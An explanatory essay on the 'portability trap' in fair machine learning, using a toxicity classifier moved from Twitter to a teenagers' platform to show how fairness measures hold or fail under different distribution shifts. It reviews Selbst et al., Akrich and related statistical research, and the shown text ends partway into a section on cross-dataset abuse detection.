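# Portability traps: using a trained model in a context it was not designed for

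## What the portability trap is

The portability trap is the mistake of reusing a machine-learning model in a social setting it was not designed for, without seeing that it may mislead people or do harm there. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named the trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They were writing for researchers in fair machine learning, a field that tries to build automated systems whose decisions do not discriminate unjustly between groups of people. Copying a model costs far less than building one, so reuse is always tempting. A hospital can buy a model built on another hospital's records, and a court can adopt another state's risk score.

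### A classifier changes platform

Suppose a company wants to detect toxic (abusive, hateful or threatening) posts on Twitter. It collects tens of thousands of tweets and pays people to mark each one as toxic or not. These marks are called labels, and the labeled tweets are the training data. A learning algorithm searches the training data for patterns that connect a tweet's wording to its label. The result is a classifier, a function that takes a new post and returns a score, here between 0 and 1.

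Before a score can lead to any action, someone has to pick a threshold, say 0.8, above which the platform flags a post for removal. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that the right threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. If the score is an accurate probability that a post is toxic, then at a score of 0.8 flagging is wrong one time in five and leaving the post up is wrong four times in five. A threshold of 0.8 therefore suits an owner who thinks that removing a harmless post is four times as bad as missing a toxic one. That is a judgment about Twitter, and it carries over when the model is reused elsewhere with the same threshold.

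To see how well the classifier works, the company runs it on 10,000 labelled tweets that it kept out of training. Of these, 1,000 are toxic. The classifier flags 800 of the toxic tweets and, wrongly, 450 of the other 9,000. Four rates summarise the result (the upright bar means "given that"):

- base rate = P(toxic) = 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%
- true positive rate = P(flagged | toxic) = 800 / 1,000 = 80%
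- false positive rate = P(flagged | not toxic) = 450 / 9,000 = 5%
- precision = P(toxic | flagged) = 800 / 1,250 = 64%

Group fairness measures compare rates like these between groups of people, for instance between women (w) and men (m) who tweet:

- demographic parity: P(flagged | w) = P(flagged | m)
- equalized odds: P(flagged | toxic, w) = P(flagged | toxic, m), and P(flagged | not toxic, w) = P(flagged | not toxic, m)
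- predictive parity: P(toxic | flagged, w) = P(toxic | flagged, m)

Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, but *Classification* reduces them to three basic families, which correspond closely to these measures. The measures can conflict. Suppose 10% of women's tweets and 20% of men's are toxic, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% for both groups. Equalized odds holds, but the other two measures fail. The platform flags 12.5% of women's tweets and 20% of men's, and its flags are correct 64% of the time for women and 80% of the time for men. When base rates differ, demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together only in trivial cases, as Buyl and De Bie (2022) note in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*. Someone has to decide which measure matters, and a sensible decision depends on what the platform is for and how a flag affects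 the person who receives it.

A second company, whose platform is used mostly by teenagers, then licenses the classifier. It starts using the model with the threshold still at 0.8 and keeps the accompanying fairness results on file. The company that built the model is the developer, and the company that uses it is the deployer. The design context consists of the people, data, labels, institution and purpose behind the original model, and the deployment context consists of their counterparts on the teenagers' platform.

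The model is the same, but nearly everything around it may have changed. The tweets may contain little of the teenagers' slang. Fifteen-year-old friends may trade insults that an adult annotator would mark as abuse, though how badly real classifiers misread young users is an empirical question. A flag that hid one tweet on Twitter may now suspend an account or send a message to a parent, in which case no one has agreed to the four-to-one judgment behind the threshold under these new consequences. The figures of 80%, 5% and 64% are still true of the tweets, but they may not hold in the new setting. As the textbook chapter puts it, classification "is specific to a population and the patterns prevalent in the population".

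### The definition and the other four traps

Selbst and colleagues define the portability trap as a failure to understand how reusing algorithmic solutions outside the social setting they were designed for "may be misleading, inaccurate, or otherwise do harm". The failure is in people's understanding, so a deployer who moves a model to a new context, tests it on local posts and finds that it works has not fallen into the trap, while one who never asks whether it will work there has, even if by luck nothing goes wrong. The definition covers more than trained models, because "algorithmic solutions" also include learning algorithms and ready-made fairness procedures, which retain much less from the setting they were developed in.

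"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes the portability trap as one of five. It attributes all five to abstraction, the habit of describing a system only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leaving out the surrounding society.

- The framing trap is to model only part of the system over which fairness has to hold, for instance a defendant's risk score but not the judge who reads it.
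- The formalism trap is to take a mathematical formula for the whole meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and remains open to political dispute.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new technology changes the behaviour and the values of the institution that adopts it.
- The solutionism trap is to forget that the best answer to a problem may involve no technology at all.

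Selbst and colleagues point out that avoiding the other traps can make a system less portable. If a designer builds the habits of one particular court into a model and picks the notion of fairness that suits that court, the system will not fit any other court. On their view, fairness and portability are in tension, and a system that seems to offer both deserves some suspicion.

### Why computer science invites it

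Part of their explanation is cultural. Programmers learn early that code that runs anywhere is more useful, skilful and elegant than code that runs in one place. This is true of a sorting routine, which works the same way on a list of names as on a list of prices. Programmers then apply the same standard to systems whose success depends on people.

Machine learning practitioners sort problems by type of task, whatever the setting, which makes it easy to reuse a model in a new one. The task might be classification (which category does this case belong to?) or regression (what number should we expect?). Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will be a bad employee are all "binary classification", so an improvement on one looks like an improvement on all. Software libraries such as scikit-learn and PyTorch follow the same scheme,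 taking in a table of data and returning a prediction.

The argument here depends on distinguishing a learning algorithm from a trained model, a distinction that Selbst and colleagues do not press. A deployer who takes an algorithm from a library and trains it on local data imports few assumptions about people. Reusing a trained model, such as the toxicity classifier, means importing parameters fitted to the old population, and usually the old labels and threshold as well.

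The authors worry most that fairness research packaged fairness in the same way. Some papers treat one fixed definition of fairness as a module and train a model to trade it off against accuracy. Others alter the training data so that any classifier trained on it will satisfy the chosen definition, and one well-regarded paper describes a "fair wrapper" that fits around any classifier. Two of the five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, co-wrote one of the papers they list as examples, which gives the criticism some credibility because it comes from inside the field.

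Each such module contains an assumption about the world, which the label "fair" conceals. One common assumption is that the recorded data are close enough to the facts that matter. Another is that the groups are broadly alike with respect to the task. If women and men post toxic messages equally often, a gap in the toxicity classifier's flag rates points to a fault in the classifier, and demographic parity is a reasonable demand. If they do not, enforcing demographic parity means removing harmless posts from one group or leaving up toxic posts from the other. Deciding which assumption holds on Twitter requires evidence about Twitter, and the answer may be different among teenagers.

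Buyl and De Bie take up the point, citing evidence that industry practitioners found ready-made fairness toolkits hard to adapt to their own models and uses. This supports the claim that fairness methods transfer poorly to new contexts. It is weaker evidence that they do harm there, since a tool that clearly doesn't fit is less dangerous than one that seems to fit.

### Two courts

Most people would hesitate to use a hiring model in criminal justice. Selbst and colleagues argue that the trap also occurs within a single domain. For example, local concerns about fairness may differ enough between two court jurisdictions that a model designed for one is unsuitable for the other.

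Their discussion of pretrial risk scores supplies the material for an illustration. Such a score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a judge sees it before deciding on release, bail or detention. Suppose the vendor guarantees that, at the recommended thresholds, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. In a court where judges follow the recommendation, the guarantee may well hold. In a neighbouring court judges overrule it often, and more readily for defendants of one race. The model is the same, and even the defendants might be statistically indistinguishable, but the guarantee is worthless in the second courthouse. (Leaving the judge out of the analysis is the framing trap. Carrying the guarantee across the county line without asking about the judges is the portability trap.)

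Courts also differ in ways that a table of defendants would not show. Some places elect their judges. Missing a hearing may mostly reflect poverty where the courthouse is far away and the buses are bad. The authors therefore doubt that statistical transfer methods, which treat a new context as a shift in the data, can represent everything that changes.

### Akrich's lamps and generators

Selbst and colleagues turn for a remedy to the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied what happened to electrical equipment when it went from France to Africa. Her study appeared in French as *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* (1987) and in a longer English version in *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), edited by Wiebe Bijker and John Law. She argues that designers have to guess at users' skills and motives, what they can afford and who will do the repairs, and that they build these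 guesses into the device. Akrich calls the result a "script" because, like a film script, it sets out the roles and the action in advance. Real users may follow the script, change it or not use the device at all.

One of her cases is a solar lighting kit with a panel, a battery and a lamp. A French government agency commissioned it, partly to provide lighting in poor countries and partly to help French solar-cell makers find a market. It was exasperating to use. The wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs, so the kit did not adapt to rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capital stocked neither the fluorescent tubes nor the sealed batteries. The contractor forbade owners to call a local electrician, who would know alternating current but not the panel's direct current, and promised to visit twice a year instead. The kit had no separate switch, so people had to use the one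 on the lamp, which was usually too high up.

The designers had reasons for these choices. Direct current saved power, and the plugs and sealed batteries kept untrained people from tampering with the system. The kit had to work in all circumstances because the designers' real client was the agency that was giving it away. They scripted the villager as someone who would leave the equipment alone.

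Akrich's other case is the petrol generator in rural Senegal. A public administration bought small generators and gave them to village youth groups, who used them for parties and plays, lent them to members and rented them to neighbours. The metal frame made a generator easy to carry from house to house. The fuel tank separated the cost of buying the machine from the cost of running it, so whoever borrowed it could pay for the petrol. A small rental economy grew up around a device that, according to Akrich, its makers had designed for other people and other places.

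Selbst and colleagues oversimplify Akrich's account. They say that both the lights and the generators failed in West Africa because the engineers had other standards in mind and had not considered how villagers would share and pay for power. In Akrich's account, the generator fitted in well, while the lighting kit, made specially for developing countries, shut its users out. Selbst and colleagues conclude that a change of context will always disrupt the outcome that a script aims at, but the generator does not support "always". Akrich's cases better support a more modest conclusion, that where a device was designed, and even whom it was officially designed for, is a weak guide to whether it will suit the people who end up with it.

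They also suggest where to look for a mismatch. Akrich admits that before she left Paris, she had not thought the plugs and the direct current were important. Their importance became clear only when actual users struggled with them. The toxicity classifier also has a script, which perhaps assumes an adult author, an adult reader and a moderator who hears appeals. Its developer may be unaware of that script, just as the kit's designers were unaware of ceiling height.

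*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) takes the more radical view that a model is not transferable between organisations, and compares the attempt to transplanting an organ without regard to the recipient's immune system. It allows that very abstract regularities may carry over, and uses this to explain why large pre-trained models succeed across many tasks. The claim is reasonable as a warning against assuming success, but as a general law it goes beyond what Selbst and colleagues' definition requires. The comparison also partly undermines the claim, because surgeons do transplant organs after testing for a match.

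### Neighbouring problems

A model can fail in a new context even when its training data is sound, though people often blame every such failure on "biased data". *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard example of biased data, Amazon's recruitment tool, which favoured men because its training data contained too few female applicants. That tool did damage without any change of context. The toxicity classifier could go wrong among teenagers even if its tweets were a flawless sample of Twitter and every Twitter user would endorse their labels.

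This distinction is not sharp, because data can be representative only of a particular population. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish the population on which a model is built and tested from the population on which it is used. They count a gap between the two as one cause of "representation bias", and give the example of data that represent Boston but not Indianapolis well. They would class the trap partly as representation bias and partly as "deployment bias", their term for using or interpreting a system in inappropriate ways. An auditor who checked the Boston data only against Boston would find nothing wrong, so an audit also has to consider where the model will be used.

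Suresh and Guttag also mention data from Boston thirty years ago, which no longer represent the city. A model can become outdated without anyone moving it. For example, a tweet classifier from 2015 gets worse as slang on Twitter changes. Statistically, ageing and relocation can look identical. But relocation happens on a particular date, and the person who signs the licence can ask for a test first. Ageing has no such moment, so the model's owner has to keep monitoring it.

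Deliberate misuse is also different, because the people responsible understand what they are doing, as would be the case if the owner of the teenagers' platform used the toxicity score to silence critics of the company. Selbst and colleagues discuss such a case under the ripple effect trap, in which a community agrees to a risk score in order to send fewer people to jail, and after a local election a new government uses the same score to keep people in jail.

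### From nursing to IT

*Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the user guide to Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness, gives an example of the trap. An employer takes a system for screening nursing job applications and reuses it for jobs in information technology. According to the guide, the jobs require different skills, and the workforces have different gender mixes. The difference in gender mix may come from the wording of job advertisements, social ideas about who does which work, and the success rates of women and men in each field.

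The difference in skills makes this a case of the trap, but a recruiter would probably notice within a day that a model that rewards experience on a hospital ward ranks programmers badly. A gender disparity would be harder to notice. Suppose the developer had checked that the nursing model shortlists women and men at equal rates. That result came from a pool of nursing applicants, with their particular careers and qualifications, so it is not evidence of the rates among programmers. The shortlist could be full of people who can write code, and the recruiter could still miss the disparity. Deleting the gender field before moving the model would not guarantee equal rates either. *Classification* shows that many features that each correlate only slightly with gender can together identify it with high accuracy.

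Fairlearn is right to say only that such reuse "could" fall into the trap. An employer who first tested the model on past IT applications with known outcomes, saw the disparity and decided not to reuse the model would have avoided the trap.

The guide doesn't specify whether the "algorithm" the employer reuses is the trained model or only the learning algorithm. If it is the trained model, everything above applies. If the employer retrains the learning algorithm on its own IT applications, the new model no longer gives weight to ward experience, and most of the problem disappears. Some of the nursing context may still survive in the list of features, the threshold for an interview, and the choice of demographic parity over some other measure. Retraining can also introduce a fault the nursing model never had, which is ordinary bias in the employer's own training data. If the IT department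 has spent years turning down capable women, the new model will learn from its records to do the same.

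## How a model that was fair in one population becomes unfair in another

When the toxicity classifier moves from Twitter to the teenagers' platform, five things may change: who writes the posts, what the posts contain, how common abuse is, which posts count as abuse, and what the platform does with a flagged post. The first four changes show up in a table of posts and labels, so statisticians can describe them with a few symbols and work out which fairness results still hold. Researchers disagree about whether the same symbols can describe the platform's response and the rest of its social setting.

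### Four kinds of shift

Three variables describe a post. X is whatever the classifier reads, here the text. Y is the correct label, toxic or not. A is the author's group, here adult or teenager. The joint distribution P(X, Y, A) gives the probability of every combination, and a distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of the design context and the deployment context. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, classify shifts by the part that changes. In the running example the main types look like this:

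- Change in group shares (demographic shift): P(A) changes. Teenagers write 10% of the posts on one platform and 70% on the other, but a typical teenager's posts are the same on both.
- Covariate shift: P(X) changes, while P(Y | X) stays the same in each group. The new platform has more slang and more talk of exams, but any given post has the same correct label in both places.
- Label shift: P(Y), the base rate, changes, while P(X | Y, A) stays the same. Abuse is rarer, but the abusive posts read like abusive tweets and the harmless posts like harmless tweets.
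- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes. "I'm going to kill you" is a threat when a stranger sends it to a politician, and it is nothing of the kind when a fifteen-year-old sends it to the friend who has just beaten him at a video game.

These types overlap. Under label shift, P(Y | X) must also change, by Bayes' rule. For example, if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities on Twitter, where 10% of posts are toxic, then 80% of posts with a score of 0.8 are toxic. If only 2% of posts are toxic on a new platform and P(X | Y, A) is the same, only 42% of posts with that score are toxic. This happens even though the definition of toxicity is the same, because a post whose text leaves some doubt is more likely to be harmless where abuse is rare. An owner who chose a threshold of 0.8 to be wrong at most one time in five is now wrong more than half the time on posts with that score.

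Usage also varies. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), another survey, defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) and label shift as a change in P(Y), without requiring anything else to stay the same. The mathematical guarantees need the stricter definitions, because each guarantee depends on part of the distribution staying fixed. Noticing new kinds of post on a platform is therefore not enough to apply a theorem about covariate shift. Barrainkua and colleagues add that most shifts in real settings are compound, meaning that several parts change at once.

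### The classifier among teenagers, in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that adults and teenagers both use Twitter, that 10% of each group's posts are toxic, and that for both groups the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 (twice the earlier 5%, to make the effects easier to see). Of 1,000 posts by either group, 100 are toxic, and the classifier flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 harmless posts. Of these 170 flags (17% of posts), 80 are correct, a precision of 47%. The flag rate, error rates and precision are the same for adults and teenagers, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity.

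The second platform also has some adult users, whose posts are like those of adults on Twitter. But only 2% of the teenagers' posts there are toxic. Of 1,000 teenage posts, the classifier flags 16 of the 20 toxic ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so it flags 11.4% of them with a precision of 14%. Equalized odds still holds, since neither error rate has changed. Predictive parity fails, because a flag is right about half the time on an adult's post and about one time in seven on a teenager's. A moderator who treats all flags alike will wrongly punish a much larger share of flagged teenagers than of flagged adults.

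If friendly insults raise the teenagers' false positive rate to 0.25, the classifier flags 245 of the 980 harmless posts along with the 16 toxic ones. It then flags 26.1% of teenage posts, with a precision of 6%. Equalized odds now fails as well, and the classifier flags teenagers more often than adults, whereas before it flagged them less often.

Either of two shifts could produce that 0.25. Suppose the classifier flags 55% of harmless banter and 5% of other harmless posts. If banter makes up 10% of adults' harmless posts, their false positive rate is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10. If it makes up 40% of teenagers' harmless posts, theirs is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.25. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of posts changes but the correct label for each post does not. The other possibility is concept shift. Twitter's annotators rightly marked certain insults as toxic and the classifier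 learned to flag them, but the same insults are harmless among friends. The deployer cannot tell from the error rate alone which shift occurred. Retraining on teenage posts labeled by annotators who apply Twitter's standard could help with covariate shift, but would repeat the mistake under concept shift.

Group shares matter even when nothing changes within either group. Let s be the share of non-toxic posts that teenagers write. Then

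overall false positive rate = 0.10 + s × (0.25 − 0.10)

which is 11.5% when teenagers write 10% of the non-toxic posts and 20.5% when they write 70%. The gap between adults and teenagers is 15 percentage points in both cases, so equalized odds fails by the same amount in both. But the classifier wrongly flags nearly twice as many harmless posts on the second platform. If the gap already existed on Twitter, an overall figure of 11.5% would have been accurate there and would have concealed it.

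### Which measures survive a change in base rates

The first step of the example, where only the teenagers' base rate fell, illustrates a general result that Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. The result assumes label shift within groups, meaning that each group's base rate may change by its own amount but P(X | Y, A) must stay the same.

Equalized odds compares only false positive rates and true positive rates across groups. A classifier's score depends only on X, and perhaps on A, so if teenagers' harmless posts have the same distribution of X in both places, they also have the same distribution of scores. The same fraction of them lands above the threshold, which means the false positive rate is the same. The same reasoning applied to toxic posts shows that the true positive rate is also the same. Any gap between groups in these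 rates, including a gap of zero, therefore transfers unchanged.

Demographic parity and predictive parity depend on quantities that contain the base rate. Write π for a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates:

- flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR)
- precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The flag rate is linear in π, with slope TPR − FPR. In the example, the slope is 0.7 and the teenagers' base rate fell by 8 percentage points, so their flag rate fell by 5.6 points, from 17% to 11.4%. Demographic parity would have survived only if the adults' base rate had also fallen by 8 points. Asiaee and Aryan show that, in general, a classifier that distinguishes toxic posts from harmless ones in both groups can satisfy demographic parity before and after a shift only if the change in base rate multiplied by the slope is the same for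 both groups, a coincidence that deployers should not count on.

Demographic parity can fail when both base rates change by the same factor, although a looser remark in the same paper suggests that it also survives this change. Suppose one group has a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.1 and a base rate of 10%, and another has a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.05 and a base rate of 16%. The classifier flags 17% of posts in each group. If both base rates double, it flags 24% in the first group and 29% in the second.

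The odds that a flagged post is toxic equal the odds that any post is toxic, multiplied by TPR/FPR. On Twitter, these odds are 1/9 × 8 = 8/9, a precision of 47%. For the teenagers, they are 1/49 × 8 = 8/49, a precision of 14%. So for a classifier with some true and some false positives, predictive parity continues to hold only if the odds of toxicity change by the same factor in both groups.

Asiaee and Aryan first checked the results on simulated data. They trained a model on two groups with base rates of 30% and 50%, then varied the rates between 10% and 70%, in opposite directions for the two groups. The equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03, while the demographic parity gap ranged from near zero to more than 0.2 along the predicted line. They also used Adult, a standard benchmark for predicting income, with gender as the group. An unadapted classifier had a demographic parity gap of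 0.189 when they set the base rates to 15% and 40%, and 0.216 when they set them to 8% and 45%.

The Adult shifts come from resampling people within each combination of gender and income, which keeps P(X | Y, A) the same by construction. The experiments therefore confirm the algebra but don't show how often P(X | Y, A) stays the same when a model is moved to a new population in practice. This assumption is hard to meet for language, because teenagers would have to joke and threaten in the same words, in the same proportions, on both platforms.

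The paper calls equalized odds an attractive choice when a deployer expects base rates to change. That is some reason to prefer it, but a fairness measure can stay constant while people end up worse off. In the example, equalized odds holds perfectly even though six out of seven flags on teenagers are wrong.

### The other shifts

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives more general conditions. The gap in flag rates between groups stays the same if each group's inputs have the same distribution in both places. The gap in error rates stays the same if, within each group, the inputs for cases have the same distribution in both places and so do the inputs for non-cases. The table applies this reasoning to each kind of shift on its own, for a fixed model and threshold.

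| What changes | What stays the same | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares | Inputs and labels within each group | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Base rates within groups (label shift) | How cases and non-cases look in each group | Can fail | Survives | Can fail |
| Mix of inputs within groups (covariate shift) | The correct label for each input | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
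| Correct labels (concept shift) | Group shares and inputs | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |

None of the three measures is guaranteed to hold under covariate shift, even though it sounds the mildest of the four because every post keeps its label. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) warns that methods that ignore this shift may satisfy a fairness definition on the training samples but violate it severely on new data.

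How severely is the question that Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) take up in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. They had already observed that equalized odds is invariant under label shift, and their main concern is the worst case elsewhere: given the old fairness gap and a limit on how far the new population differs from the old, how large can the new gap be? For demographic parity under covariate shift, let f be a group's old flag rate, and let w(x) be how common an input x is in that group in the new place divided by how common it was in the old one. With two groups,

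new gap ≤ old gap + the sum over both groups of √( f × (1 − f) × Var(w) )

where the variance is taken over the old inputs. Suppose the adults' posts stay the same, while half of the teenagers' old posts are of kinds that disappear and the other half are of kinds that become twice as common. Then w is 0 or 2 for the teenagers, its variance is 1, and with f = 0.17 the gap can grow by up to 38 percentage points. (In this particular shift the flag rate can at most double, a rise of 17 points. The bound has to cover every shift with the same variance, including worse ones.)

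Under label shift, Chen and colleagues' bound on violations of demographic parity grows with the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This difference is larger for a more accurate classifier, so its flag rates follow the base rates more closely and its demographic parity is easier to upset. Chen and colleagues call this a trade-off between accuracy and transferable fairness. The trade-off holds for demographic parity, which a coin flip satisfies in any population, but it does not extend to equalized odds.

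Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018, using simple classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and comparing women with men. They moved classifiers between states, and from 2014 to 2018 within a state. Differences between states looked much more like covariate shift, and changes over time much more like label shift. The bounds held approximately even though neither assumption was exactly true, but for moves between states the demographic parity bound was informative only at some thresholds. Chen and colleagues also warn that combining the two bounds does not cover a compound shift, which is a serious limit if compound shifts are as common as Barrainkua and colleagues claim. This limit does not undermine Chen and colleagues' practical proposal that a published fairness result should come with a statement of how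 much shift it can withstand, much as a measurement comes with an error margin.

Some guarantees require no data from the new population. A predictor is multicalibrated if its scores are accurate on average in the whole population and in every one of a large collection of overlapping subgroups. The usual way to estimate an average in a new population, such as the share of toxic posts, is to reweight the old data until it resembles the new. Under covariate shift, a suitably multicalibrated predictor does about as well as the best reweighting from a class chosen in advance. *HappyMap* (2023) attributes this result to Kim and colleagues, who call it universal adaptability. Intuitively, reweighting gives some kinds of post more influence and others less, so scores that are accurate within each kind stay accurate for any mixture. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the guarantee to a broader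 family of error measures, and cites evidence that such predictors match and often beat standard reweighting, both overall and within subgroups.

The guarantee holds only if each input keeps its correct label and the true weights are in the chosen class, or close to it. Even then, it covers only accurate averages, which do not equalise flag rates or error rates between adults and teenagers. Both this approach and the bounds of Chen and colleagues also have a problem when a slang term appears in none of the tweets. The term's old frequency is zero, so the ratio w has no finite value, and no reweighting can make the old posts represent the new ones.

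### Guarantees for a changing group mix

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, study what happens when only the group shares change. They start from a general result that includes the formula above for the overall false positive rate. When everything within each group stays the same, an overall rate changes linearly with one group's share, and the slope equals the gap between the groups' rates. In their example, a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of the other, so the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%. A model satisfies demographic parity exactly when this line is flat. They propose defining fairness as the stability of a model's predictions when the population changes.

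Their training method aims to keep the overall rate near a target level as well as constant across group mixes. It trains many predictors, each on data reweighted to a different group mix, and combines them. The resulting bound holds for every group share in a chosen range, so the developer doesn't need to know the mix where the model will be used. They tested the method by training an income model on data from California and applying it to 11 other states. Its rate of positive predictions stayed closer to the target than the rates of the comparison methods, two of which drifted below the target in states with a larger proportion of white residents. The rate still varied somewhat between states, because states differ in more than racial composition. On the Adult benchmark, under demographic parity, the method lost more accuracy than the comparison methods at low levels of unfairness.

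The choice of target is open to question. Taturyan and colleagues set it to the average prediction of an ordinary model on the training data, so an income model that stays near the target predicts high incomes about as often everywhere as in California. That is appropriate only if high incomes are about as common everywhere. Applied to toxicity, the method could hold the teenagers' platform to Twitter's flag rate even though abuse there is five times rarer. It would then guarantee against one kind of shift while still assuming that abuse is as common on the new platform as in the design context.

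They also describe changes in group composition as the main cause of deployment bias in practice, but give no evidence for so general a claim. Chen and colleagues' census data offer some support, since race shifted by far the most between states of the variables they report. But a change in group shares does not change the gaps between groups, so it cannot explain why a model that was equally accurate for two groups in one place is not in another.

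### Whether a joint distribution can describe a social context

The doubts that Selbst and colleagues have about statistical transfer methods apply to this whole approach. They allow that domain adaptation and transfer learning, the standard techniques for moving a model between datasets, make models portable to a limited degree. Stated step by step, their argument that this is not enough runs:

1. Fairness is a property of what a whole institution does to people. Before a trial, the outcomes that count are release, bail and detention, and a risk score is only one influence on them.
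2. The transfer techniques represent a context, in the words of Selbst and colleagues, "merely as shifts in the joint distribution of features and labels".
3. Two contexts can have the same joint distribution and still differ in ways that affect fairness.
4. Therefore the techniques cannot tell those contexts apart, and a guarantee stated in their terms can hold in both while one of them treats people unfairly.

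The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Selbst and colleagues support with examples but do not state in this form. One example is the two courts with identical defendants and different judges. Another comes from their discussion of the consequences of errors. In hiring, a false positive leads the employer to hold an unnecessary interview, whereas in a pretrial decision it can keep a person in jail. A hiring model and a risk score could have the same error rates for the same groups, but equal false positive rates would still matter much more in the courtroom. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes a similar mistake, in which researchers draw a box around the part of a system they study and then assume the box is right for a new context, for example by treating loan decisions like pretrial detention.

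These examples make the third premise hard to deny. The second is easier to reject because it describes a common practice that probability theory does not require. Suppose the classifier's false positive rate is 10% for both adults and teenagers, but moderators reverse half of the wrong flags on adults and only a tenth of those on teenagers. The platform then removes 5% of adults' harmless posts and 9% of teenagers'. The joint distribution of texts, labels and groups does not include this difference, but a modeller can add a variable that records what the moderator did. The difference is then an ordinary gap between two rates.

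In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) simulate how a fair predictor becomes unfair when lenders' decisions change the outcome it predicts, which is whether an applicant goes on to own a home. A low-income applicant has a 30% chance of owning a home without a loan and an 81% chance with one, because a loan multiplies the odds by ten. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants of either sex, so about 45% of them become owners. A predictor that relies on income predicts that none of them will, which is correct 55% of the time for both women and men. Then the lenders see the predictions and, to help, approve more of the low-income applicants of one sex. If that approval rate reaches 90%, about 76% of those applicants become owners, so a negative prediction is correct only 24% of the time for them but still 55% of the time for the other sex.

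The applicants and the predictor are the same, but people acted on the score and so changed P(Y | X, A), which is a concept shift. Predictive values are no longer equal across groups, although the share of each group that receives a positive prediction has not changed. Mishler and Dalmasso propose judging fairness by what would happen to each person under one fixed decision, for example if nobody received a loan. The chances of those outcomes do not depend on what lenders do. They are harder to estimate, because nobody observes what would have happened to an applicant under the other decision. In practice the modeller has to assume that the data record everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

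Schrouff and colleagues show that an analyst can also work out afterwards which parts of a context changed. They took a model that recognises skin conditions, trained on patients from two US states, and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. They drew a diagram of which variables influence which, then tested whether the patients' demographics, the skin conditions and the images differed between the two places after accounting for the variables that influence each. All three differed, so none of the requirements for fairness to transfer was met. This is good evidence that the mathematics of distribution shift can diagnose a failure. However, the diagnosis needed labelled cases from Colombia, and a deployer often has no labelled cases from the new context when deciding whether to use a model there.

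Selbst and colleagues are closer to this reply than their remark about joint distributions suggests. To avoid the framing trap, they advise drawing the system's boundary around at least one social element as well as the technical one, and they accept that step-by-step modelling, done well, may capture enough of the setting to support useful claims about fairness. They expect it to fail where people disagree politically about what fairness requires, where the relevant facts cannot be measured, or where the model would become too complex to compute. Their claim that a joint distribution of features and labels cannot express social context is literally correct, but it does not show that a richer statistical model would fail too.

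One difficulty with adding variables is that the deployer has no data on moderators' decisions with the classifier until they start using it, and how they respond may change as they get used to it. Selbst and colleagues make the same point about judges, who may treat a risk score differently once they see it every day. A pilot can supply figures, but only for the early months.

Collecting more posts can't show how bad each kind of error is. The threshold of 0.8 suited an owner who considered removing a harmless post four times as bad as missing a toxic one. If a flag now sends a message to a parent, the new owner might consider a false flag nineteen times as bad as a missed toxic post. The right threshold would then be 0.95, provided the score is an accurate probability. A formula can calculate the threshold from this ratio, but someone with the authority to decide, and preferably some contact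 with the teenagers, has to choose the ratio.

Finally, Y may be the wrong thing to predict. Suppose the teenagers' platform bought the classifier to stop bullying, and much of the bullying consists of polite messages telling one girl that she isn't invited. Annotators on both platforms could agree that those messages are not toxic. P(X, Y, A) could be identical on the two platforms, with the same error rates and fairness measures, and the classifier would still miss much of the bullying.

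## Toxicity classifiers applied to other speakers and younger users

Researchers have often trained an abuse classifier on one collection of posts and tested it on another, and it nearly always does worse on the second. In its new setting, a classifier may catch almost all of one kind of abuse and very little of another, and it may wrongly flag some speakers much more often than others. There is plenty of evidence on moves between platforms, but most of the evidence on dialect is older, and there is little on age, which matters most to the owner of the teenagers' platform.

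### From Wikipedia to Twitter

In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) trained a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets. They fine-tuned the language model BERT, which means they trained it further, on about 160,000 labelled comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Ten crowdworkers had judged each comment, and it counted as toxic if most of them found it rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave the conversation. Two other research teams had labelled the tweets under their own definitions.

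| Label the tweet's annotators gave | Share the classifier got right |
|---|---|
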